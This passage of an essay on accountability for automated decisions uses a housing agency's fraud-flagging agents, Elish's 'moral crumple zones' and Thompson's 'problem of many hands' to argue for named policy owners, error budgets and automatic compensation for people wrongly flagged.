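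In a second version, Herbert rejects April because a computer system recommended rejecting her. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert cannot see its reasoning and has good reason to trust it because it is accredited. He did not know he was discriminating, so he is not accountable in the same way. He can explain why he followed the system but not why it recommended rejecting April, and the decision reveals nothing about his values. April has suffered discrimination, but Herbert is not responsible for it in any of the three senses.

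A caseworker who signs whatever the agents recommend is in much the same position. The director is not, because she knew how many honest people her threshold would flag. She can answer for that number, and in choosing the threshold she judged how much a false accusation matters. If that judgment is indefensible, she is accountable for it too. With the foster carers, her position is closer to Herbert's, because she did not know about them. But she could have found the pattern by testing pairs of claims, so accreditation would be a weak excuse for her.

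Better explanations would help Herbert, but they do not guarantee tracing. The agents might explain clearly that a foster carer's allowance put her over the limit, and the caseworker might still have no power to change the rule. Kozlovski also considers the Uber self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Declaring the safety driver responsible would not be enough to satisfy the tracing condition, because the person responsible needs suitable training and a system that allows them to act.

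### Reviewers who take the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what happens when an organisation ignores that requirement. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in a critical tank, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the accident started with a blocked pipe, and the plant's managers had known about problems with that pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

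Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, and a reviewer can also be careless. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same time, information and authority would probably have stopped the error. A housing reviewer who has ten minutes with a file and ignores a letter about a loan may fail this test, but one who has 0.72 seconds per claim cannot fairly be blamed for missing the letter. If the director knows from planted errors that her reviewers miss most mistakes, she cannot rely on their signatures as a safeguard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that blaming people who lacked control is both unfair and hard to enforce in court.

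### The problem of many hands

When blame moves up from the reviewer, it may be spread among several people and organizations. The legislature demanded less fraud, a supplier built the scoring model, an analyst left foster carers out of the test claims, and the director approved the threshold. With so many contributors, it is difficult to find anyone responsible, which Thompson calls the "problem of many hands".

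Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility in the foster carers' case looks fragmented, since the analyst may be responsible for the gap in the tests and the director for launching without asking what the tests covered.

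Thompson thinks people accept excuses too easily in these cases. An official might say that someone else would have approved the threshold if she had refused. If that excused her, it would also excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. But he concedes that the harm an organisation does can be greater than the sum of its members' faults.

He proposes assigning responsibility for the organisation's design in advance. Specific people would monitor how the organisation works and change it or recommend changes. If they neglected this duty, everyone would know whom to hold responsible for the neglect, even if many others had contributed to the harm. These overseers need to be independent and knowledgeable, but the two requirements can conflict. A former caseworker would know the agency's weak points but might be reluctant to criticise her friends.

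At the housing agency, the named owner of the fraud policy should be able to raise the threshold, order tests and suspend flags. Without those powers, she too would be blamed for errors she had little control over.

### Error budgets, compensation and revision

Software engineers use the term "error budget" for the amount of failure they will tolerate before they must stop adding features and make repairs. The director could ask the legislature to approve a budget of 3,000 wrongful flags per million claims, with no more than 1% of honest claims wrongly flagged in any group. The stricter threshold would meet the overall limit, but flagging every foster carer would break the group limit. The agents would then have to stop flagging foster carers until someone fixed the problem.

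The budget should also limit missed fraud. Staff may start to treat 3,000 wrongful flags as an allowance, so the owner should lower the figure whenever an easy precaution could reduce errors. She would also need random checks of flags, with extra checks for small groups.

Compensating honest people who are wrongly flagged would make the agency take account of costs that now fall on them. At $5,000 for each fraud stopped, the looser threshold looks better in the agency's accounts because it saves $40 million, compared with $25 million for the stricter one. If the agency pays $3,000 to each honest person it flags, the looser threshold costs $59.4 million in compensation and loses money overall. The stricter one costs $8.9 million and still saves about $16 million. The agency should pay automatically when it clears someone, because people who have just lost two months' rent may not have the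 energy to make another claim. It still has to prevent the errors it can, because money cannot undo an eviction.

The duty to revise becomes stronger as the agency learns more. Fried may be right that identified victims do not matter more than statistical ones, but knowing who the victims are usually makes it much easier to protect them. Before the audit, finding the foster carers among a million claimants required a good test or a lucky appeal. Now the agency can protect them by adding one line to its policy. If its agents flag another 500 foster carers in the next million claims, the director will have chosen to allow those errors.
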